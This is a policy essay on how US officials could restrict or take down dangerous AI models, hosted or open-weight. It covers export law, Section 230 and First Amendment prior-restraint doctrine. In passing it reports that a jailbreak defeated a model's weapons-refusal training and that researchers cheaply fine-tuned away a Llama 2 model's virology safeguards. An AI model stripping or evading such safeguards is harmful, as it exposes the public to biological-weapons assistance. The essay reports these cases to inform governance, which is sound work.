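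The government could add that emergencies sometimes justify harm to innocent owners. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed American oil companies' storage terminals to keep the enemy from using them. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the terminals. Cutting off a server for an hour would do far less damage and would also deny an attacker something he needed.

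These precedents are still a weak basis for orders to a lawful company. *Caltex* decided only whether the owners should receive compensation, and it arose in a war zone with an invading army nearby. The AI company is not using force against anyone, and most of its customers are doing harmless work. Officials can usually act against the attacker by arresting him or asking the company to close his account, without taking control of the whole service. Jackson also warned in *Youngstown* that the commander in chief of the armed forces does not automatically command the country's industries.

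The argument from necessity would weaken once the government could reach someone at the company or a judge became available. It might justify disconnecting one attacker for an hour, if the people carrying out the order had lawful authority to do so, which is a particular problem for troops. It would not justify keeping a model offline for weeks to prevent possible misuse by unknown people. In Case B, there would be no single server to disconnect, and the websites hosting the weights could raise the same objections as the company in Case A.

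## What can be done once a model's weights are public?

In Case B, American officials could probably persuade the main websites and cloud companies to remove a dangerous model, but they could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Officials would depend heavily on the companies' cooperation, because export law mostly stops applying once the weights are public.

### Where the copies go

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them as a torrent, a file that users pass directly between their computers. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies continued to circulate.

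Weights would spread faster in Case B because the developer releases them on purpose. The developer would probably upload them to Hugging Face, the best-known public library of AI models. Cloud companies would then offer the model as a service, individuals would download it, and foreign websites would host copies.

People also modify the models they download. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, from March 2024, cites MIT researchers who spent $200 on computing to remove a Llama 2 model's safeguards on virology. The altered model answered questions even when the user said they planned to release a biological weapon. Altered versions are hard to trace because changing a single number in the weights changes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that websites can use to find exact copies.

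The effects in this table are rough judgements, since no government is known to have tried to remove a major open-weight model.

| Where the copy is | Can an American order reach it? | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Yes, with a legal basis | Very small after release, though the developer can help identify copies |
| American distribution site | Yes, with a legal basis | Large for casual users; none for people who already have the weights |
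| American cloud service offering the model | Yes, with a legal basis | Large for people without powerful computers |
| Rented server running a customer's own copy | Yes, once investigators find it | Stops one user |
| Private computer | One at a time, usually with a warrant | Stops one user |
| Foreign website or cloud | Rarely, without help from that country | Small, unless the foreign government cooperates |

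A cloud company that offers the model by name can withdraw it within minutes. But if customers rent empty servers and load the weights themselves, the company may not know which model they are running and would have to inspect their files to find out.

The government has some influence over foreign cloud companies because many of them need American chips. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users. The rule could help investigators find a customer, but it does not control which models the customer runs. Officials also have no established procedure for making American internet providers block a foreign site that hosts a copy of the weights. Congress abandoned bills in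 2012 that would have allowed such blocking for piracy sites.

### The export exclusion for published software

The EAR, the Commerce Department's export rules, do not cover most published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as when it is posted on an open website.

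This exclusion rules out most of the export powers officials might use in Case A. As Mayer Brown explains, the provision behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic lets the Commerce Department control items "subject to the EAR", and published software is not. The rule on exports for biological weapons work, § 744.4, has the same limit. Officials could therefore send an "is informed" letter before the developer uploads the weights, but after the upload the letter would probably have no legal effect.

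Whether weights count as published depends largely on the licence. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share it, so those weights are almost certainly published. A developer that approves each user and forbids sharing would have a much weaker claim to the exclusion.

The Biden administration's control on model weights would not have helped either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control exempted published weights, closed models less powerful than the best published one, and closed models made by giving a published model limited extra training. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the control in May 2025, but the text was still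 in the regulations in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access removed it.

The rule on US persons, § 744.6, applies regardless of the item involved, so it still applies after a model's weights are published. An American cloud company would need a licence to run a public model for a customer if it knew that this might assist biological weapons work. Officials can use the rule to cut off a known suspect, but not to remove the model for everyone.

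The Commerce Department could also narrow the exclusion, which already has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun. The gun exception followed a long dispute with Defense Distributed, a Texas company that posted the design of a 3D-printed pistol in 2013. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the company to remove it. The company complied, but copies stayed on other websites throughout the dispute. The company also sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued.

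A similar exception could cover model weights that fail a test for biological danger. The department could put it into effect immediately, because Congress exempted most export rules from the usual public comment process. But a website might comply by blocking foreign visitors while still letting Americans download the model. A site could also challenge a removal order as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

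### Why a host might remove the model

Officials' quickest option is to ask the sites hosting the weights to remove them. These sites generally reserve the right to remove harmful material, and in 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. Officials can share their evidence with a host, but threatening one that refuses would raise First Amendment problems. The developer can also ask, but if it released the model under the MIT licence, it has already given everyone permission to share copies and cannot easily use copyright law to stop them.

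A host has some protection from private lawsuits under Section 230 of the Communications Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If an attacker used weights from a distribution site and victims' families sued the site, it would probably rely on this rule in its defense. Under *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a leading appeals-court decision, a service keeps this protection even after someone warns it about the material.

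Section 230 does not protect anyone from federal criminal law. A site that kept supplying an identified weapons group after an FBI warning could be prosecuted for material support, even if section 230 barred civil claims against it. Leaving the file up for unknown visitors would be much harder to prosecute.

It is less clear whether section 230 would block a civil injunction under § 177, the biological-weapons law. Section 230 has an exception for enforcement of any "Federal criminal statute". Courts have generally refused to extend this exception to private plaintiffs who seek damages under criminal laws. A government request for an injunction under § 177 looks more like enforcement of the criminal ban, but no court appears to have decided the question. Even if the exception applied, the government would have to prove that the host knowingly assisted a weapons project.

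A company that runs the model for customers is in a weaker legal position than one that only stores the weights. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that others provide, but a chatbot's answer may count partly as the work of the company running it. Justice Gorsuch raised this possibility during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, but the Court has not ruled on it. Cloud companies that run the model would therefore have a stronger reason to withdraw it quickly.

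Section 230 also helps a host that wants to cooperate, because it protects good-faith removal of material the host considers objectionable. A developer or customer would have difficulty winning damages over the removal.

Congress could pass a law making hosts liable. Lawfare reported in September 2026 on proposals to do this for companies that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

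### Would a ban only push the model underground?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the government should ban models that fail a safety assessment. He thinks a ban could work because an attacker would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which reduce harm even though some people break them.

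MacCarthy quotes the opposing view from Tony Peng, an AI reporter, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes. Peng expects a ban to stop legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad download the model.

MacCarthy exaggerates how much an attacker needs the large platforms, since torrents and foreign mirrors also offer the weights. The gun comparison is also imperfect because nobody can copy a gun in minutes for almost nothing. But Peng's argument is mainly about getting the weights, and an attacker also has to run the model, which is hard if it is large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Without a cloud company, an attacker would have to buy expensive equipment, find a foreign service or use a weaker model.

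The model's size therefore matters a great deal, and some biology models are small. Evo, which designs DNA and proteins, has 7 billion numbers in its weights, few enough to run on a good gaming computer. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Less than a month after the release, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, somebody had trained it further on data about the outer shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies, are not known to cause disease, but the example shows how quickly an outsider can add knowledge that a developer left out.

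A ban would also take the model away from outside researchers, who examine open weights to find flaws and test safeguards. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that a mix of open and proprietary models helps defensive tools spread. An August 2026 article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models.

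In Case B, quickly removing the model would be worth trying if it was large, new and clearly more dangerous than the alternatives. Removal would stop casual users and might delay a careless attacker, but it would do little against someone who already had the weights and a suitable computer. Officials would have to find that person through DNA orders or other evidence and then get a court's permission to seize the machine. Spreading false copies to confuse downloaders would raise separate legal problems, especially if the military or an intelligence agency did it.

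### The Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and American companies use them widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. It also describes a November report by Republicans on two House committees, which warns that such figures could greatly understate the total because OpenRouter cannot count models that companies run on their own computers.

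A sudden ban would disrupt products unrelated to biology. Anysphere built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. According to National Law Review, about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. Officials would have to decide whether an order against a base model also covered every product built from it.

American officials have little direct power over a Chinese developer. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that, under the 2025 export control, the government claimed authority even over weights trained in China if the developer had used advanced chips subject to American controls. But the control did not cover open-weight models. The government could use its powers over technology from foreign adversaries to restrict copies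 inside the United States, but probably too slowly to prevent most downloads. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said sanctions are possible, though the Berman Amendment might limit them.

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing dangerous weights. Tech Policy Press infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider their risks unacceptable. Beijing's policy may be changing. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, August 2026) describes an emerging approach in which companies could freely release basic models, the most advanced models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China.

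On October 16, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies and took comments until November 15. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's technical thresholds for AI models include two trillion parameters (the numbers in the weights) and a place in the world's top ten on certain rankings. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering covered exports immediately, but it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. If the final rules cover free downloads, they could prevent a future Case B involving a Chinese model but could not retrieve weights already public.

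### Measures before and after release

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, examined whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor their risks or promote openness. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA acknowledged that restrictions could make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data. But restrictions could also slow safety research and drive talent abroad, and the risk would remain if other countries kept releasing similar models. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks without imposing immediate restrictions, and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

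The Trump administration has been more permissive. In August 2026, it told leading AI companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might review exempt models later if their capabilities improved sharply. MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights neither makes it safer nor justifies skipping testing.

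By November, officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They had not restricted the models. In a crisis, officials would know from the disclosures which companies to warn, though disclosure would not stop an attacker.

Several proposals would make release depend on how dangerous a model is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose levels of access for specialised biology models, which would also make their use easier to oversee.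 Somebody would have to decide which scientists qualify. If developers give recipients the weights themselves, a single recipient can defeat the system by leaking them, as the LLaMA leak shows.

The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) would allow most measures against already public models only after the federal government finds that a model poses an unacceptable biological risk, for example through standardised tests. This would spare harmless models, but the finding could take longer than the few hours in which removal is most effective. The government could save time by deciding in advance which tests to use and which officials would interpret them.

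A size threshold would be quicker to apply than a test of what a model can do, but less reliable, because it would miss a small but dangerous model that the test would catch. President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined the models of greatest concern partly by size, starting at tens of billions of parameters, so Evo fell below the threshold.

If a model failed the test, officials could start by asking distribution sites to remove it and cloud companies to stop offering it. A general ban on hosting or using the model would come later, be much more burdensome, and probably need a new law. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that the government prepare narrow export controls on the most dangerous open models but not impose them yet. It also wanted officials to ask whether equally dangerous models were available from sources the United States could not control. If they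 were, removing one model would deprive researchers of a useful tool and barely hinder an attacker.

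## Would the First Amendment block a takedown?

The First Amendment would probably not block a short-term order requiring an AI company to stop its model from giving dangerous answers about biology, if officials can show a judge what the model produced and the judge rules quickly. An order that shuts off a whole model indefinitely would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would also stop millions of harmless conversations. Courts have not ruled on either kind of order or settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

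The First Amendment restricts Congress, federal agencies, courts and the states, but not private companies. An AI company can therefore withdraw its own model without raising a constitutional question, unless officials order or pressure it to do so.

### Are code and model weights speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required a licence to publish it, and the State Department refused him one for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that the source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel said it was not deciding whether object code, the form that a computer runs, was also speech.

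*Bernstein* is famous among programmers, but Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that it has no legal force, because the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then settled. Other courts adopted the panel's reasoning without giving code complete protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which a law professor brought so that he could post encryption programs online, an appeals court held that source code was speech but that judges should also consider what it can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it.

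Model weights are much less like ordinary language than source code is. Rozenshtein argues that people do not use weights to communicate with one another. A large model has billions of them, and even a skilled engineer cannot understand them by reading them. He also rejects the idea that an object becomes speech because people can learn from it. In an example he borrows from Orin Kerr, another law professor, letting somebody take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

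Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect courts to leave weights unprotected. They think courts would protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They compare a model to a skyscraper, which has functional parts such as lift shafts as well as expressive architecture. They acknowledge the possible reply that a lift shaft carries people, whereas a language model's function is to produce language. An essay in Lawfare goes further and treats language models as "pure speech", which would give them the strongest protection.

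Rozenshtein's account of weights is more convincing, but it would not decide a takedown case by itself. He accepts that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Similarly, the government cannot ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. The appeals courts also disagree about when computer code counts as speech, and in August 2026 litigants asked the Supreme Court to settle the question.

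### Who is speaking when a chatbot answers?

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) argues that nobody communicates when a chatbot produces an answer, because the developer did not choose the words, the user did not write them, and the model has no speech rights. Salib still accepts some weaker protection, because people use these systems as tools for speaking and listening. According to a Lawfare survey of the debate, other scholars reach a similar conclusion by arguing that no human knows what the model will output, or that the model has no intention to communicate.

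Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, takes the developers' side in another Lawfare essay. He compares an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The company guides what the model says by choosing the training data, writing the algorithms and adjusting the model with human feedback, even though it does not approve each sentence. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on developers' editorial control. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies can be exercising editorial judgment when they choose which posts to display.

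The publisher argument is weakest for the weapons instructions, the answers that matter most in Case A. The company trained its model to refuse weapons questions and a jailbreak bypassed that training, so the company can hardly claim that those instructions are its own editorial message. The argument is much stronger for the model's ordinary answers, which a complete shutdown would also stop.

Users have First Amendment interests as both speakers and listeners. They speak through a chatbot when they use it to draft a letter or a political advertisement, and Mark and Scher think courts would protect this even if the tool sometimes produces something unexpected. The Supreme Court protected listeners in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The foreign authors'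 own rights did not matter, because the people receiving the mail had a right to read it. That reasoning could protect someone who reads a chatbot's answer even if Salib is right that the answer is nobody's speech.

Early rulings support users' First Amendment claims more than developers'. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. MTSU's First Amendment website reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Conway's ruling with a Georgia state ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive. Mondaq's *The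 Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that in August 2026 another federal judge rejected social media platforms' claim that their algorithm-driven feeds were their own speech, holding that the feeds mostly reflect users' interests.

TechFreedom criticises Judge Conway's position as contrary to law and logic. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Courts are unlikely to accept that result and will probably find some way to protect ordinary answers. The easiest way is to rely on the listener's interest, because courts would not have to decide who the speaker is.

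### When may the government stop speech in advance?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops expression before it occurs. Courts distrust these orders more than later punishment because the public never gets to judge the material. Three cases define how much evidence the government needs to justify one.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a county attorney used a state nuisance law to close the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and regularly attacked Jews. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the publisher, holding that officials could sue him for libel after he published but could not silence the paper in advance. The majority allowed rare exceptions, such as stopping someone from revealing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

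The Nixon administration tried to use such an exception in 1971 after the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Lower courts temporarily stopped publication while they considered the case. After 15 days the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block disclosure only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

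Mark and Scher treat Stewart's phrase as the general test, although only one other justice joined his opinion. Several justices also stressed that Congress had not authorised the courts to stop publication. This weakens the government's position in Case A, because no statute clearly authorises a judge to ban an AI model's answers.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest precedent for weapons instructions. The *Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to secret documents and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He found that it contained important ideas that were not public, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which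 expressly allows injunctions against disclosing nuclear weapons data.

The order lasted about six months. Then a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the *Progressive* printed its article. No higher court ruled on whether the order was constitutional, and the decision does not bind other judges.

A biological case could resemble this one. A model can combine published facts into a method that nobody has published, as Morland did. If officials have a transcript containing a workable method for making a contagious pathogen, they can show it to a judge and explain the harm, as the government did in 1979. But a judge could ban Morland's article, a single text, without affecting the rest of the magazine, while a model can keep producing new versions of the dangerous answer along with everything else people use it for.

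### Would a court treat a takedown as a prior restraint?

Some free-speech advocates already classify the June 2026 export order against Anthropic as a prior restraint or a licensing system. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) does so because the company needed government approval to keep operating an expressive product. EFF compares the order to the old controls on encryption software. That comparison is weaker than EFF suggests, because the plaintiff who challenged those controls in *Bernstein* wanted to publish code, while Anthropic's users never received any code.

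The government would prefer to defend a takedown as content-neutral regulation, which restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content. A city may limit loud concerts at night, for example, whatever the music. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such a rule, which must serve an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. If a rule depends on the content of speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the government usually loses.

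*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how helpful intermediate scrutiny can be to the government in a national-security case. Congress had required ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to sell the app's American operation or lose the services of American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech, and it applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million American users, a problem that did not depend on what the videos said. The justices also gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security.

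The TikTok ruling gives the government only limited support in Case A. The Court stressed that the ruling was narrow. It relied on the government's concern about data collection and did not need to approve the argument that China might manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. In Case A, officials are worried about the answers themselves. Congress also passed the TikTok law after years of investigation and gave the company months to comply, so an official who writes a letter one evening cannot expect the same deference.

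Government lawyers could still argue that they are regulating a dangerous function. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting model weights concerns what the weights enable people to do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. The Supreme Court also focused on function in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when it let New York close an adult bookshop because customers were using the building for prostitution, a reason unrelated to the books. But a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen does so by producing text, and officials would object to it because of what the text explains.

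Mark and Scher accept that screening for biological danger will probably require filtering by content, and that weapons instructions would still count as speech under the First Amendment. A court would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny to an order requiring a biology filter. A complete shutdown looks more neutral because it stops answers on every subject, but that breadth also makes it harder to defend. The government would do better to order the filter and face strict scrutiny than to shut down the whole model in the hope of a more lenient test.

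It can sometimes pass that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on this training, even though the ban depended on what the group would say. Six justices accepted that any help could free up a terrorist group's resources for violence. As Mark and Scher emphasise, the Court did not require proof of an imminent attack.

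Mark and Scher think a law against AI-assisted biological weapons could succeed on similar grounds. The government's interest would certainly be compelling. Their comparison works well for a known terrorist group but less well for a general takedown, because *Holder* concerned help that Americans deliberately coordinated with named organisations. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) describes its analysis as a starting point for future work. It mainly considers a permanent licensing system, so its optimism does not automatically apply to an order improvised in an emergency.

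### Do weapons instructions have any protection?

The government could avoid these tests if the dangerous answers fell into a category of speech the First Amendment does not protect. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists incitement, true threats and obscenity among the existing exceptions. No exception covers information just because it is dangerous.

Incitement is the least useful exception here. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked about revenge at a rally. It held that the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus is not urging anyone to release it, and the user may need months of laboratory work first, so the harm might not be imminent.

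The exception for speech integral to crime fits better. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), a union of ice sellers picketed a supplier to make it agree to stop selling to non-members, which would have broken Missouri's antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because the speech was part of an illegal scheme. Likewise, the First Amendment doesn't protect a bank robber's directions to the getaway driver. Nor would it protect a company that knowingly coached an identified person through a biological attack.

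*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) applied a similar idea to a published manual. In 1993, a hired killer murdered a woman, her disabled son, and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following many of the instructions in a book called *Hit Man*. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. To get an early ruling, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to help criminals as well as other readers. The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit, and Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

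*Rice* may not apply to an AI company, which would deny what Paladin conceded and could point to the safeguards it had built. The court itself suggested that a publisher who merely foresees misuse might have a stronger defence. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes a case at the other extreme, in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable for the book's mistake, fearing that such claims would discourage authors from writing about anything dangerous.

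Judges may soon have to decide where chatbots fall between these two cases. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence. A ruling would help show how courts treat practical advice to an attacker. It would not settle whether the First Amendment blocks a takedown, because the lawsuit seeks to hold a company liable after the harm.

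These cases suggest that what a company knows about a customer's intent matters a great deal. When the FBI has shown the company that a particular customer wants to kill people, neither the company nor the customer has much of a free-speech argument for continuing the conversation. When an unidentified student receives the same answer, the government cannot assume a criminal purpose and will probably have to pass strict scrutiny.

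### What would make a fast order lawful?

An emergency order is much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it includes the safeguards that the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state censors. The Court overturned his conviction because the censors could block a film for a long time before a judge considered it. It held that the censor must be the one to go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before then must be brief, and that the judge must decide promptly.

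Mark and Scher add that officials need clear standards for their decision. They think these safeguards would be unnecessary for a content-neutral rule, but an agency would be unwise to rely on winning that argument. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for courts to settle the weights' status. The same advice makes sense for an emergency takedown, where a court deadline would burden the government very little.

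The law sets no fixed limit on how long a restraint may last before a judge rules. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about customs agents seizing allegedly obscene pictures, the Supreme Court required the government to start court proceedings within 14 days and generally finish them within 60. A model used by millions would justify a much shorter deadline. Officials could reasonably stop the dangerous answers at once, ask a judge to confirm the order within a day or two, and return with fuller evidence a week later.

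Officials should also call the company before asking the judge for an order. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court invalidated a ten-day order against a white supremacist group's rally because local officials had made no effort to notify the group of the hearing. An AI company's lawyers can join a call within an hour, so the government would rarely have a good excuse for leaving them out. The judge could examine the dangerous transcript privately to keep the method from spreading.

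A court can order an AI company to cut off a user without addressing the First Amendment. The Gold Report's *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech* reports that in April 2026 a California state judge ordered OpenAI to suspend the account of a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for possible mass-casualty weapons activity, but an employee had restored it. OpenAI argued that such a court order raised First Amendment problems. According to Volokh, who followed the hearing, the judge did not address the argument, and the user had no chance to speak. The case is probably a poor guide to how a court would treat a general takedown, since the order covered one man and lasted only until a further hearing.

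Narrow tailoring would usually matter more than the exact deadline. In Case A, even a crude biology filter would leave people free to discuss politics, write code or get help with their taxes. The Supreme Court has said that a restriction need not be perfectly tailored, so a court might uphold one that caused a few days of excessive refusals if the company kept improving the filter.

A complete shutdown is defensible only if the company cannot block the dangerous answers another way. An engineer could give the judge evidence that each attempted filter had failed. The order should end automatically once a filter works. The June export order against Anthropic had no end date and did not require a court hearing.

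### When a telephone call becomes a threat

Officials may not need any of this if the company agrees to act. The First Amendment allows the government to persuade, so officials can share a transcript, explain why it alarms them and ask the company to block the answers.

The First Amendment forbids officials from using threats to make a company suppress speech that the officials could not suppress directly. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressured insurers and banks to drop it after a school shooting. According to the complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped working with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

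Officials cannot avoid this rule by labelling a group terrorist. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Examining the free speech fallout at UVU, The Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) describes a case in which Florida's governor declared a Muslim civil rights group a terrorist organisation and threatened to withhold state benefits from its supporters. A company withdrew from producing the group's podcast. A federal judge, relying on *Vullo*, blocked the order because it unconstitutionally pressured others to cut ties with the group.

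In Case A, advice could be hard to distinguish from a threat. An official may truthfully tell a company that knowingly helping an identified weapons group is a crime. It would be much riskier to suggest that the company might lose government contracts, or that regulators might examine its unrelated businesses, unless it withdraws the model. AI companies depend on export licences and federal customers, so even a polite request could frighten them. After the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, a company might reasonably interpret a request as a threat even if the official did not intend one.

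*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes informal government requests harder for the public to challenge. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they could not bring the case because they had not shown that government pressure caused the removals or was likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials.

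AI companies also have their own reasons for blocking weapons instructions, so a user who loses access after an FBI call would have similar trouble proving that the government was responsible. But *Murthy* did not approve what the officials had done. A company that received a threat could sue on its own behalf and use the emails as evidence. The caller should therefore record what the government asked for and why, and that the company was free to refuse.

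### Orders in Case A and Case B

The predictions below assume that officials have a statute to rely on, because the First Amendment limits the government's powers and does not create new ones.

| Order | Speech affected | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Close an identified attacker's account (Case A) | One person's conversations | Lawful if there is good evidence of his purpose |
| Block dangerous biology answers (Case A) | Weapons instructions and some legitimate science | Probably lawful with specific evidence and prompt court review |
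| Shut off the whole model for a few days (Case A) | Everything its users ask | Uncertain; depends on whether a filter could have worked |
| Keep the whole model off indefinitely (Case A) | Everything its users ask | Probably unlawful |
| Remove weights from a distribution site (Case B) | Sharing and using the model | Plausible in the first hours, weaker as copies spread |
| Ban research papers about the model (Case B) | Scientific writing | Very unlikely to survive |

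In Case B, the government starts with the better argument about whether the material is speech, because it would be removing a file of numbers that people cannot read. Most users run models through a cloud service, so officials could address much of the concern about users' rights by removing the downloadable weights and leaving a filtered, hosted version online for ordinary questions. This would not help researchers who need the weights themselves, and their published explanations of how the model works would remain protected speech.

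A court might also leave a removal order in place for a long time without deciding whether it is constitutional, as happened with Defense Distributed's gun designs. The company argued that the State Department had imposed a prior restraint on its code. Its early challenge failed partly because the public interest favoured the government, according to Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*. Huang notes that the case settled after three years without resolving whether the code was speech.

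Copies on other sites would weaken the government's constitutional argument in Case B. Under either level of scrutiny, the government must show that its restriction would reduce the danger, and a judge would ask what removing one copy achieves when others are easy to find. The government could reply that it does not have to solve the whole problem at once, but that reply would become less convincing as copies spread.

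## When may officials search, seize or disable a private server?

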